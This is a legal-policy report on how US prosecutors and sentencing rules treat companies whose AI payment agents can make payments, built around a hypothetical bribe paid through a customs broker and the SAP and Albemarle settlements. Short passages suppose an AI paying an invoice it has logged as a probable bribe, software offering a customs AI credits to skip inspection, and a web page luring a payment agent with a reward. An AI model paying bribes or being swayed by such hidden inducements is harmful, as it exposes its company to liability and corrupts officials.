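# What US prosecutors expect of companies whose AI systems can make payments

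## How a company answers for payments made by its staff or its software

US federal law holds companies, as well as people, responsible for crimes. When the Department of Justice investigates a company for bribery or fraud, its prosecutors also examine the company's compliance program, meaning the policies, controls, training, monitoring and discipline meant to prevent and detect crime. Their assessment affects whether they charge the company, how much it pays and what it must change. Prosecutors developed their expectations of these programs for companies in which people approve the payments. Some companies now use payment agents, which are AI systems authorized to approve, initiate or make payments without a person acting on each one. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which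 the administration officially calls "Super Intelligence".

The crimes predate AI payment systems, and they depend on what people knew and intended. A hypothetical case shows the difficulty this creates. A US-listed equipment maker lets an AI agent pay invoices of up to $50,000. The agent pays a customs broker twelve invoices of $40,000, or $480,000 in all. The broker passes money to a foreign official, and the company gains $6 million. A junior buyer at the company learns where the money is going and lets the payments continue.

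### The ban on bribing foreign officials

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in 1977. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had discovered that more than 400 US companies had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in bribes abroad, according to *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (second edition, 2020), a handbook by the Department of Justice and the SEC.

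*Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers*, a section of the U.S. Code, applies to listed companies and their officers, directors, employees and agents. They may not corruptly offer, pay, promise or authorize anything of value to a foreign official to help the company obtain or retain business by influencing an official act or securing an improper advantage. They also may not pay anyone else while knowing that some of the money will go to an official for that purpose. The equipment maker's payments to its broker fall under this second rule.

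A bribe can violate US foreign bribery law even if it doesn't win a contract. In *United States v. Kay* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the law can cover bribes to cut customs duties and sales taxes, because lower costs give the payer an edge over competitors. In 2010, a freight forwarder and six of its oil and gas customers paid a total of more than $235 million to resolve charges that they had bribed customs officials in more than ten countries.

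The statute has a narrow exemption for payments that speed up a routine act, such as processing a visa or connecting the power. It did not cover an Oklahoma company whose subsidiary paid Argentine customs officials about $166,000 to clear equipment that lacked required certifications and to get a lower rate of duty. The equipment maker could use the exemption only if the official did nothing discretionary in return, which is unlikely given a $6 million gain.

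To violate the FCPA, a payer must act "corruptly", which means intending the official to misuse his or her position. The plan doesn't have to work. The Department of Justice and Securities and Exchange Commission describe a New York real estate broker who promised a $2.5 million bribe and gave a middleman $500,000 toward it. The middleman had no relationship with the official and kept the money, but the broker was still convicted under the FCPA. To convict an individual, prosecutors must also show that he or she acted "willfully", which means knowing in a general way that the conduct was unlawful. To convict a company, they must show corrupt intent but not willfulness.

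When a payment goes through a middleman, prosecutors must also prove that the payer knew it would reach an official. Under the FCPA, a person knows this if he or she is aware of it or firmly believes it. Awareness of a high probability is also enough, unless the person actually believes the opposite. This rule covers willful blindness, which the Supreme Court described in general terms in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact very probably exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough. In one FCPA trial, over a scheme to bribe officials in Azerbaijan, the defendant knew that corruption there was pervasive, knew his partner's reputation and had set up companies to shield himself from liability. An appeals court upheld the judge's instruction that the jury could treat conscious avoidance as knowledge, and noted that the judge had told jurors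 not to convict for negligence.

Prosecutors often prove this kind of knowledge from warning signs, such as an outsized commission, a vague description of services or a request for payment to an offshore account. Twelve identical invoices, each $10,000 below the payment agent's limit, might be another. But someone has to see these signs for them to prove knowledge, and a payment agent removes people from the step where an accounts clerk might have noticed them.

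### Books, records and accounting controls

The FCPA's accounting provisions depend much less on anyone's state of mind. Under 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(2), listed companies must keep books that accurately and fairly reflect their transactions in reasonable detail. They must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, transactions happen only as management has authorized. "Reasonable" here means what would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

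The SEC can enforce both duties in a civil case without proving bad intent, but a criminal case requires more. Under 78m(b)(5), no one may knowingly circumvent or fail to implement a system of controls, or knowingly falsify the books, and the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section limits criminal punishment to willful violations.

Suppose the equipment maker's ledger records $480,000 of customs brokerage, but part of that was a bribe. The books are then wrong, regardless of who knew. Whether the company's controls were adequate is more debatable. No invoice exceeded the payment agent's $50,000 limit, so the company could argue that every payment followed management's general authorization. The SEC could reply that management never authorized bribes, and that a dollar limit, if it was the only check, gives assurance only about the size of an invoice. The SEC probably has the stronger argument, though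 the law requires only "reasonable" assurance, so the company has some room to disagree.

### Bribes and kickbacks at home

Inside the United States, 18 U.S.C. 201 bans the bribery of federal officials. 18 U.S.C. 666 covers corrupt payments to people who work for state and local governments, or for private organizations, that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal benefits. No general federal law bans commercial bribery, in which one business pays another's employee for favorable treatment, but prosecutors can charge it under other laws. The Travel Act makes it a federal crime to use interstate commerce to carry on certain state-law offenses, including commercial bribery. The wire fraud statute covers employees who cheat an employer of their honest services by taking bribes or kickbacks. (In a typical kickback, a seller returns part of the price to the employee who chose that seller.)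 Separate statutes ban kickbacks in federal contracting and federal health programs. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission say that a private bribe can also violate the accounting provisions.

In this report, an inducement is anything of value that someone offers, pays or accepts to sway a decision improperly, whether as a bribe, a kickback or a hidden commission.

### From the employee to the company

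Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", a company is liable for a crime that an employee or agent commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine's use in criminal law in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) write in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the government must prove that at least one individual employee satisfied every element of the offense, including the mental state. The three are lawyers at Covington & Burling and welcome limits on corporate liability, but on this point they follow the Justice Department's own manual.

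A company can be liable even if the employee is junior or disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent disobeyed the manager's instructions by threatening to stop buying from a supplier, and an appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction. A good compliance program is therefore no defense to the charge. The requirement of some benefit to the company is a more useful limit on liability. An employee who takes a kickback for choosing an overpriced supplier, for example, is usually cheating the company rather than benefiting it.

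The equipment maker's buyer was helping the company, or at least was not stealing from it. Whether the buyer committed a crime is less clear, because criminal law rarely punishes a person for merely failing to stop something, and knowing about a bribe is different from intending one. Prosecutors would look for an act, such as confirming that the broker had done the work or answering a query from the payment agent so that the next invoice went through. They would also want to know when the buyer found out about the bribe, because the buyer, at least, had no guilty mind before then. If prosecutors could establish both the act and the date, the company would answer for a bribe paid by its software, whatever the buyer's rank.

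### Why software cannot supply the guilty mind

This argument does not work if a payment agent takes the buyer's place. The FCPA uses "agent" in its older legal sense of a person or firm that acts on another's behalf and under its control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The FCPA defines knowledge in terms of "a person's state of mind", and the general definition of "person" in federal statutes covers individuals, companies and other associations but does not mention software.

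A current AI system can write in its log, in plain English, that an invoice is probably a bribe, and then pay it. The system may know this in the everyday sense, but in law the text would be evidence of what the company's staff could have learned by reading the log. An employee who read it and let the payment go through knew that the invoice was probably a bribe. If nobody read it, there is no person whose knowledge could be attributed to the company.

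None of this protects people who use software as a tool. The Department of Justice and Securities and Exchange Commission give the example of an executive who wants a contract abroad and tells others to pay "whoever you need to" among officials there. The executive has violated the FCPA even if no bribe follows. Typing the same words into a payment agent should make no difference, since the corrupt intent is still the executive's. The result changes when software arrives at a bribe unprompted. In a December 2026 memorandum, the Attorney General took the position that unplanned AI behavior does not by itself create criminal liability, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

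The FCPA is harder to apply when the bribe goes to software. Suppose a foreign customs office uses an AI system to decide which shipments to inspect, and an importer's software offers that system computing credits or a glowing review for letting a container through uninspected. The FCPA bans giving things of value to a foreign official, which the U.S. Code defines as an officer or employee of a government or a person acting for one. An AI system is none of these, so if no human being receives anything, the central element of the crime is missing.

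The same gap exists between private companies. State commercial bribery laws typically target a benefit that someone gives an employee or agent without the employer's knowledge. A seller's web page might promise the equipment maker's payment agent a reward for choosing the seller's product. If the reward is money that goes to the equipment maker, it is hard to distinguish from a discount. If it is only a number that the software was trained to increase, no person has benefited and no employee has been disloyal. Fraud law may fit better, at least where the seller hid the offer from human readers and the company overpaid because of it. All of this is inferred from the wording of the statutes. Bribery law becomes relevant again if a person benefits, such as an official's cousin or a programmer who takes a cut.

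### If no employee knew

If the buyer in the example had never found out, the official would still have got the money and the company would still have gained $6 million, but nobody on the staff would have known why.

Prosecutors would look first at the broker, who knew all the facts. A company answers for its agents as well as its employees, so if the broker was legally the company's agent and paid the bribe partly to benefit the company, the broker's guilt might be enough to make the company liable. Whether the broker was an agent would depend largely on how much control the company had over the broker's work, and an independent firm that serves many importers in its own way is unlikely to count as one. Prosecutors would also look for a manager who was willfully blind, such as one who moved this broker's invoices to the payment agent so that no one would have to read them.

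Failing that, prosecutors might try to combine what different employees knew. For example, a logistics clerk might have known that the broker was the official's brother-in-law, while an accountant knew that the fees were far above the market rate. The leading authority for this approach is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On each of 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but this bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different facet of the reporting rule, then "the bank knows them all." The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers tried with it.

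The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large corporations divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so. It also approved a second way of proving willfulness, by showing that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties as an organization. The decision probably doesn't help a prosecutor pursuing a company over a payment system that nobody watched, because on Nyquist and colleagues' reading the result rests on one employee's willfulness. The evidence included testimony that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer".

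Later courts have mostly refused to extend the idea from knowledge to intent. A federal court in Pennsylvania accepted in 1990 that employees' knowledge can be added together but wrote that specific intent cannot. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a plaintiff combine innocent knowledge held by different officials. In the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric for willful violations of pipeline safety law, the judge let stand an indictment that prosecutors had obtained on a broader theory, but told the jurors at trial that they could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully. Nyquist and colleagues point out that the cases behind the broader theory involved a specific regulatory duty, a definition of "willful" loose enough to include reckless disregard, and facts that suggested deliberate disregard of the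 rule. Foreign bribery does not center on a reporting duty, and it requires corrupt intent. Combining what the clerk and the accountant knew would not establish that intent, because neither of them had it.

The Justice Department's FCPA guidelines of June 2025 also direct prosecutors to focus on individuals' misconduct and not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". In December 2025 senior officials repeated that a corporate case should generally rest on an individual whom prosecutors could also charge, though they allowed for exceptions. Nyquist and colleagues warn that courts dislike companies that deliberately compartmentalize knowledge, and that prosecutors might cite a company's own policies as evidence of a guilty state of mind. Written instructions to a payment agent could well serve as evidence of such a policy, but this is a guess, since nobody has yet had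 to make that argument in court.

If no employee knew, the bribery charge is weak unless the broker counts as the company's agent or someone deliberately avoided finding out. A criminal charge over the accounting controls is also difficult, because it requires a knowing and willful violation. The SEC's civil case is barely weakened. The ledger is just as wrong, and the controls look worse, because $480,000 went out and no one in the company understood what it was for.

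### How a case can end

Few of these cases reach a jury, because companies usually settle. The mildest outcome is a declination, a decision not to prosecute the company, usually on condition that it gives up its gains from the misconduct. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charge so long as the company keeps to the terms. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but suspend it, then dismiss it if the company keeps to the terms. A guilty plea leaves the company with a conviction, which can make it lose government contracts. Any of the agreements may require a monitor, an independent person whom the company pays to test whether it is carrying out the terms.

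One bribery scheme can lead to several kinds of resolution. A French financial group and a US investment manager paid more than $90 million in commissions to a sales agent to win business from Libyan state institutions, and the agent used part of the money for bribes. The French group entered into a deferred prosecution agreement, one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty, and the US firm got a non-prosecution agreement. Together they paid about $600 million in penalties.

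The choice among these outcomes is largely up to prosecutors, who consider the company's compliance program even though it is not a defense. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) (the Evaluation) lists the questions that the Department's Criminal Division uses to judge a program. The answers help prosecutors decide whether and in what form to resolve the case, how large any monetary penalty should be, and what compliance obligations should follow, such as a monitor or regular reports to the Department. The program also affects the fine calculated under the federal Sentencing Guidelines.

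In the version where the buyer is guilty, the equipment maker could argue that one junior employee got around sensible controls. Prosecutors would want to know who, if anyone, checked what the payment agent paid for, and whether the buyer had a safe way to report the broker. They assess the compliance program both at the time of the offense and when they decide on charges, so fixes the company makes after the twelfth invoice can still affect the outcome.

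## 1991 to 2023: credit for a compliance program at sentencing and in charging

Credit for compliance programs began as a rule about fines. In the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges. According to a Senate report on the act, white-collar criminals had been getting fines small enough to write off as a cost of doing business. The Commission wrote guidelines for individuals first, then spent several years on guidelines for companies. At hearings in the late 1980s, witnesses discussed whether a company's own efforts to prevent crime should reduce its fine, and the Commission took up the idea.

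The resulting rules, Chapter Eight of the Guidelines Manual, took effect on November 1, 1991. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the Commission's review of the first thirty years, describes the chapter's approach as "carrot and stick". Since *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges have had to consider the Guidelines but have not had to follow them.

### How the fine formula works

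The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) contains the formula for the fine. It is Chapter Eight as it stood before the Commission raised the dollar amounts in 2026. A judge multiplies a base fine by each of two numbers that reflect how blameworthy the company was, which gives the bottom and top of the range for the fine.

The base fine is the greatest of three amounts:

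- the company's gain, meaning its extra before-tax profit from the offense;
- the loss that the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly;
- an amount from a table, which rises with the "offense level", a score for the seriousness of the crime.

The judge then calculates a culpability score, starting at 5 points. If people with authority took part in the offense or tolerated it, the judge adds 1 to 5 points, depending on their seniority and the company's size. The judge also adds 1 or 2 points for a recent history of similar misconduct, 1 or 2 for violating a court order or probation, and 3 for obstructing justice.

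An effective compliance program takes 3 points off a company's culpability score under §8C2.5(f). The company can get a separate reduction for how it behaves after the offense. It gets 5 points off if it reported the offense promptly, before any imminent threat of disclosure or investigation, cooperated fully, and accepted responsibility. It gets 2 points off if it cooperated fully and accepted responsibility but didn't make such a report, and 1 point off if it only accepted responsibility.

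A score of 5 gives minimum and maximum multipliers of 1.0 and 2.0. At 10 or more they are 2.0 and 4.0, and at 0 or less they are 0.05 and 0.20. One company could therefore pay eighty times as much as another with the same base fine. The judge also adds to the fine any gain that the company has not otherwise given up.

### What earns the three points and what forfeits them

To qualify under §8B2.1, a program must be generally effective at preventing and detecting crime. Missing the offense that led to the conviction does not necessarily disqualify it. At a minimum, the company must:

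1. set standards of conduct and internal controls;
2. have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior person responsible for it, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
3. make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority;
4. train its directors, managers and employees, and its agents where appropriate;
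5. monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the program periodically, and let people report suspicions without fear of retaliation;
6. back the program with incentives and discipline;
7. respond to any crime it detects and fix the weaknesses that allowed it.

The company must also periodically assess its risk of crime and adjust its compliance program to match. Many of these requirements date from 1991, but the Commission strengthened them in 2004, after Congress ordered a review in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Commission made training mandatory, including for senior people, and required companies to promote an ethical culture.

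A company with a good program can still lose the credit if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities, although it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. It can also lose the credit if a senior executive, the head of a unit with at least 200 employees, or a person responsible for the compliance program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. If the person involved ranked lower but had substantial authority, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, and the company may try to prove otherwise. In a company with fewer than 200 employees, a senior executive's involvement generally creates the same presumption instead of an outright bar.

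Since 2010, the rules about who was involved have had an exception. It applies only if the people who run the compliance program report directly to the board and had no part in the offense, the program detected the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company reported it promptly.

"Willfully ignorant" has a broader meaning here than willful blindness has under the FCPA. It covers anyone who failed to investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to do so. A finance manager who ignored a payment agent's warnings about twelve identical invoices might not know enough to be guilty of bribery, but the company could still lose its three points because the manager didn't investigate.

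### The equipment maker's fine

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raise the dollar amounts in the tables for inflation and take effect on November 1, 2026, unless Congress acts to stop them. Earlier offenses keep the older fine tables, so this example assumes that the equipment maker's payment agent made all twelve payments after that date.

The bribery guideline starts at level 12 for a payer who is not a public official and adds 2 levels for more than one bribe. The company's $6 million benefit adds 18 levels because it falls between $5 million and $15 million. The total is level 32, for which the new table gives $40 million (the old one gave $30 million). The base fine is $40 million because that is more than the company's gain. If the official held a high-level or sensitive position, 4 more levels would raise the base fine to $100 million.

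Suppose also that the company has more than 50 employees and a clean record, that the junior buyer had little discretion, and that the company has separately given up its $6 million gain. The formula then gives these ranges:

| What the company does after the offense | Without program credit | With program credit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cooperates nor accepts responsibility | Score 5: $40 million to $80 million | Score 2: $16 million to $32 million |
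| Cooperates and accepts responsibility | Score 3: $24 million to $48 million | Score 0: $2 million to $8 million |
| Also reports the offense promptly, before any threat of exposure | Score 0: $2 million to $8 million | Score −3: $2 million to $8 million |

If a company's culpability score started at 5 or lower, the credit reduces its fine range by the largest proportion when the company cooperates but did not report itself. If the company did report itself, the credit does not change the range, though a judge may consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within it. A company that knew about the offense and kept quiet loses the credit because of the delay. The credit therefore helps most when the program was good in general but failed to detect this offense before investigators arrived.

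Statutory maximum fines complicate the example. If prosecutors charged the whole scheme as one conspiracy, the maximum would be twice the gain, or $12 million. When the bottom of the guideline range is above the statutory maximum, the maximum becomes the guideline fine. A company that did not cooperate would therefore face $12 million with or without a good program. A company that cooperated would face $12 million without credit for its program and between $2 million and $8 million with it. Prosecutors could raise the maximum by charging more offenses. Twelve separate bribery counts would carry up to $2 million each, and a willful accounting violation up to $25 million.

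### Where a payment agent fits

Chapter Eight has no category for software that spends money. The U.S. Sentencing Commission defines an agent as "any individual" whom the organization has authorized to act on its behalf. It defines "substantial authority personnel" as individuals who exercise a substantial measure of discretion, and gives the example of someone authorized to negotiate or approve significant contracts. The equipment maker's payment agent may do part of that person's job, but it fits neither definition because it is not an individual.

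This can make a large difference to the fine. Suppose a purchasing manager with authority over significant contracts had approved the broker's invoices while knowing about the bribes. The judge would add 2 points for the manager's involvement and presume that the compliance program was ineffective. At a score of 7, the range before any statutory maximum would be $56 million to $112 million. If the payment agent had approved the same invoices and only the junior buyer had known about the bribes, the judge would not add the points or make the presumption. If the company then earned credit for its program, the range would be $16 million to $32 million. Read literally, the Guidelines let a company reduce its potential fine by moving discretion from a manager to software.

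A pending Supreme Court case, *Beaird v. United States*, could affect these definitions because they are in the Commission's commentary, not in the guidelines themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* explains that the question is whether courts must still treat such commentary as authoritative unless it is unlawful or plainly misreads the guideline. At the October 2026 argument, the justices seemed skeptical of the case for ending that deference, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Even if they ended it, the gap would probably remain, because the guideline that adds points for involvement refers in its own text to "an individual within substantial authority personnel".

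A payment agent fits more naturally among the company's internal controls, which the Commission counts as part of the program's "standards and procedures". Under the commentary on risk assessment, a company whose salespeople can set prices must have procedures to prevent and detect price-fixing. By the same reasoning, a company whose software can pay customs brokers abroad should have procedures to prevent and detect bribes. The software's bad decisions would then add nothing directly to the culpability score, but could show that the program did not qualify for the three-point reduction. The Commission has not addressed the question, so this is an inference from the text.

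The rule on delay is also hard to apply to software. If the payment agent logs a warning about an invoice in March and nobody reads it until September, the company may have "become aware" only in September, in which case a report in October is probably prompt. A prosecutor could argue that a company with a working program would have read the log in March. The better reading is probably that a person must be aware, as with knowledge under the FCPA, and that the unread log counts against the company's monitoring instead.

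### How rarely courts have given the credit

From fiscal year 1992 through fiscal year 2021, federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations, and Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 received the reduction for an effective program. Not all of the others were eligible, because the fine formula does not cover some crimes, including environmental ones, and judges need not complete it for organizations that cannot pay. Judges applied the formula to 2,421 organizations, and about one in 220 of those got the credit.

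About 70 percent of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and nearly 90 percent of the organizations with available data had no compliance program to get credit for. Fiscal 2021 was the only year in which more than half reported having a program, at 58 percent.

Of the 11 successful organizations, six had fewer than 50 employees and ten were privately owned. Seven received points for involvement in or tolerance of the crime, which normally counts against program credit. None had reported itself. The court records do not describe the programs in enough detail to show what persuaded the judges.

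The credit has remained rare. None of the 35 organizations that judges sentenced under the formula in fiscal 2022 had an effective program, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizational Offenders*. One of 45 received the credit in fiscal 2023, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations*, and one of 36 did in fiscal 2025, according to its *Sentenced Organizations*. No organization received the larger reduction for self-reporting in fiscal 2025, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

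These numbers could mean that judges apply a very strict standard, that a conviction usually shows the program was bad, or that companies with good programs rarely reach sentencing. The Commission's data can't show which explanation is right, because it covers only convictions and leaves out deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. In fiscal 2025 the Commission recorded only four organizations whose main offense was bribery.

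### From sentencing to charging

A discount on a fine does little for a company that a conviction could destroy. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors indicted it in 2002 for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court reversed its conviction in 2005, too late to save it. Most companies would survive a conviction, but many would make large concessions to avoid one.

In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, issued a memorandum that listed the existence and adequacy of a company's compliance program among the factors prosecutors should weigh in deciding whether to charge the company. The Justice Department later wrote these factors into its manual for prosecutors. A program could now help a company obtain a deferred prosecution agreement or avoid charges altogether. Prosecutors had wide discretion in making that decision, while judges gave credit for a program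 at sentencing by applying the published formula in the sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors still commonly use that formula in settlements to calculate a penalty range before they apply any discount for self-reporting or cooperation.

The Guidelines listed what a program should contain but gave prosecutors little help in judging whether it worked. In February 2017 the Criminal Division's Fraud Section published the first version of the Evaluation, developed under the Department's first corporate compliance expert. Several of its questions suit a payment agent well, although the Section wrote them with people in mind. Prosecutors were to ask how the company had funded the misconduct (through purchase orders or petty cash, for example), what could have stopped the money from going out, and how the people who approved payments knew what to look for.

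In 2019 the Criminal Division reorganized the document around three "fundamental questions" from the Department's manual, which remain its structure:

1. Is the program well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, so that it functions effectively?
3. Does it work in practice?

The topics under these questions draw on the elements in §8B2.1, but the Department of Justice tells prosecutors to treat them as "neither a checklist nor a formula". A company therefore cannot calculate how much credit its program will earn in a charging decision, although it can at sentencing.

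The 2020 revision put more weight on resources and data. Prosecutors were to ask whether compliance staff had enough access to company data to monitor and test transactions promptly. In the equipment maker's case, they would ask whether anyone in compliance could see the broker's twelve invoices together, and whether anyone had looked. The March 2023 revision added questions about employees' use of personal devices and messaging apps, and about whether companies tied pay to compliance, for example by taking back bonuses after misconduct. A further revision in September 2024 added questions about AI.

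### The problem of paper programs

If a program can reduce punishment, a company may build one for show. William Laufer, in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999), argued that companies can buy compliance much as they buy insurance. Once managers expect the program to protect the company, they have less reason to be careful, and they can shift the blame to junior employees who broke the written rules. The equipment maker, for example, could blame the buyer and say little about the executives who let software pay brokers subject only to a dollar limit.

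Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that courts and regulators cannot easily tell an effective compliance program from one that only looks effective, so companies can copy the visible parts, such as codes of conduct and training. Krawiec thought this led to too little deterrence and heavy spending on structures that may not reduce misconduct.

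Judge Diana Murphy, who chaired the Sentencing Commission, had taken a more favorable view in *Promoting Compliance and Ethics* (Murphy 2002). She argued that the Guidelines encourage far-reaching programs and had created a new occupation, advising organizations on how to build them. The new occupation is good evidence that companies responded to the incentive, but it doesn't show that they committed fewer crimes. Krawiec saw compliance professionals as part of the problem, since they profit from demand for programs whether or not the programs work.

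The economic defense of giving credit is stronger. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen pointed out that if a company is liable whatever it does, it may prefer not to look for crime, because anything it finds could be used to punish it. Rewarding companies for looking can correct this. Arlen's argument supports rewarding detection and reporting more than having a program, and the sentencing formula roughly follows that order, with up to 5 points for reporting and 3 for the program.

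The Evaluation's third question, whether a program works, is the Justice Department's practical answer to the objection, since a paper program should fail that test. The strength of this answer depends on how rigorously prosecutors test programs, and settlement documents usually give prosecutors' conclusions in only a few sentences. The sentencing statistics are some evidence that judges have not been giving credit for paperwork, but no comparable figures exist for charging decisions, where the credit is worth more.

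Payment agents could make a compliance program easier or harder to judge. An investigator can give a copy of the software a hundred invoices, some with signs of bribery, and count how many of the suspicious ones it pays. This tests the program more directly than reading training records. But AI can also write a plausible background check on every supplier in seconds, so a thick file is weaker evidence that anyone examined the supplier.

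The United Kingdom gives companies much more for a good program. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if someone who performs services for it bribes another person to win business or an advantage for the company, but it has a full defense if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In the United States, the same proof could only reduce the company's punishment. Since September 2025, a similar UK offense of failing to prevent fraud has applied to large organizations, with a defense of reasonable procedures. The British bribery offense is also easier to prove when no employee knew of the bribe, because a bribe by a broker who performs services for the company can be enough. The defense can fail, as it did in 2018 when a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, which had argued that its general policies and financial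 controls were adequate for a business of its size.

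## 2008 to 2024: what settlements and monitors required of payment controls

A settlement can turn the Evaluation's general questions into duties for one company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024) with SAP, a German software company with US-registered securities, has six main parts:

1. a statement of facts that the company admits;
2. a penalty;
3. a term, in this case three years;
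4. minimum requirements for the compliance program, in Attachment C;
5. a schedule of reports to prosecutors, in Attachment D;
6. certifications that executives must sign.

Prosecutors filed two conspiracy charges against SAP and suspended them. They did not charge Albemarle, a North Carolina chemical manufacturer that signed a non-prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), but most of its terms are similar to SAP's.

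### The facts a company must admit

SAP admitted that its employees and intermediaries bribed officials in South Africa and Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. The bribes brought the company about $103 million in profit. SAP may not contradict the statement of facts in public, or dispute it in court if prosecutors revive the charges.

In August 2016, a senior official of the city of Johannesburg texted an SAP employee to ask whether to send bank details or take cash. SAP's South African subsidiary then paid about $155,000 to an intermediary and recorded it as a sales commission. Three days later, the intermediary passed the money on. Its managing director emailed the SAP employee a signed commission agreement and wrote that the "payment has gone". The employee deleted those words before forwarding the email for processing, so the colleagues who processed it saw what looked like an ordinary commission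 agreement.

To win a contract with South Africa's water department, SAP used two intermediaries and paid each 14.9 percent of its revenue from the deal, the most it could pay an intermediary without approval from much more senior people. One intermediary passed on a bribe of about $216,000. When SAP looked into that intermediary in 2017, after the bribe, it found no financial statements, no employee tax returns and no sign of activity at the business address.

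Albemarle's managers approved the suspicious payments themselves. The company sold catalysts to oil refineries through agents who earned a percentage of sales. In January 2013 its agent in Vietnam, who was earning 4.25 percent, asked for another 4 percent and told a sales representative that the extra money was for officials. Albemarle refused at first but agreed to 6.5 percent in 2014. A vice president in Belgium wrote that paying so much was something "I would never do", but did not object as long as another director agreed.

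An AI system that compared each invoice with the approved commission rate would probably have paid all of these. SAP's intermediaries stayed within the limit, and Albemarle had followed its approval process when it raised its sales agent's rate. The warning signs were in text messages, in emails about why the sales agent wanted a higher commission, and in the intermediary's empty office.

### How prosecutors set the penalty

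Prosecutors calculated SAP's penalty with the sentencing formula. The base fine was $150 million and the culpability score was 6, which gave a range of $180 million to $360 million. The score included no reduction for an effective compliance program. Prosecutors started a tenth of the way up the range, at $198 million, and took off 40 percent for cooperation and remediation, which left $118.8 million. SAP also had to give up its profits.

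Albemarle's penalty was set 45 percent below the bottom of its fine range. The company disclosed the bribery before prosecutors knew of it, but about 16 months after first hearing the Vietnam allegations. That was too late for full credit. It paid a total of more than $218 million to the Justice Department and the SEC, according to the IRS's *Albemarle to pay over 218 million dollars* (2023). Both companies also received small reductions for withholding bonuses from employees involved in the misconduct.

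### What the companies had to change about payments

Attachment C of the SAP agreement repeats the statutory standard for internal accounting controls but is more specific about third parties. Before and during a relationship with an agent or business partner, SAP must:

- record the business reason for using the third party;
- investigate its reputation and any relationships with foreign officials;
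- make sure the contract describes the services specifically;
- check that the third party is "actually performing the described work";
- check that the pay is in line with what others earn for similar work in that industry and region.

Where appropriate, SAP's contracts must also let it audit the third party's books and end the relationship if the third party breaks the anti-corruption rules.

These terms would have exposed the equipment maker's problem more reliably than a $50,000 limit on invoices. To meet them, someone would have had to ask what the customs broker did for $480,000 and what other brokers charge.

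SAP's agreement has one sentence on data, which requires that compliance staff have enough "direct or indirect access to relevant sources of data" to monitor or test transactions promptly and effectively. The agreement does not specify how many transactions to test, which patterns to look for or how many bad payments the tests may miss. SAP could therefore comply with a fairly weak system, at least until prosecutors objected to its reports.

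The companies had made more drastic changes before they settled. SAP stopped paying sales commissions to third parties anywhere in the world. It set up a team to audit its partners and suppliers, and extended its data analytics to more than 150 countries. Albemarle stopped using sales agents, ended its contracts with hundreds of distributors and other sales representatives, and stopped tying its sales staff's pay to the amount they sold. It also used data analytics to measure how well its compliance program worked.

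The law firm Davis Polk concluded in *SAP resolves FCPA case for $220 million* that data analytics can earn a company some credit, but less than other core compliance measures. That seems right for these two cases. Both companies stopped making the kind of payment that had been used for bribes, which is more dependable than trying to spot the corrupt payments among thousands of legitimate commissions. A company can't always do this. For example, an equipment maker that imports goods will probably still need a customs broker, even though it may be able to switch to a different one.

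### Reports, certifications and breach

Neither company had to hire a monitor, because prosecutors decided that each company's improvements and its promise to report on its own progress were enough.

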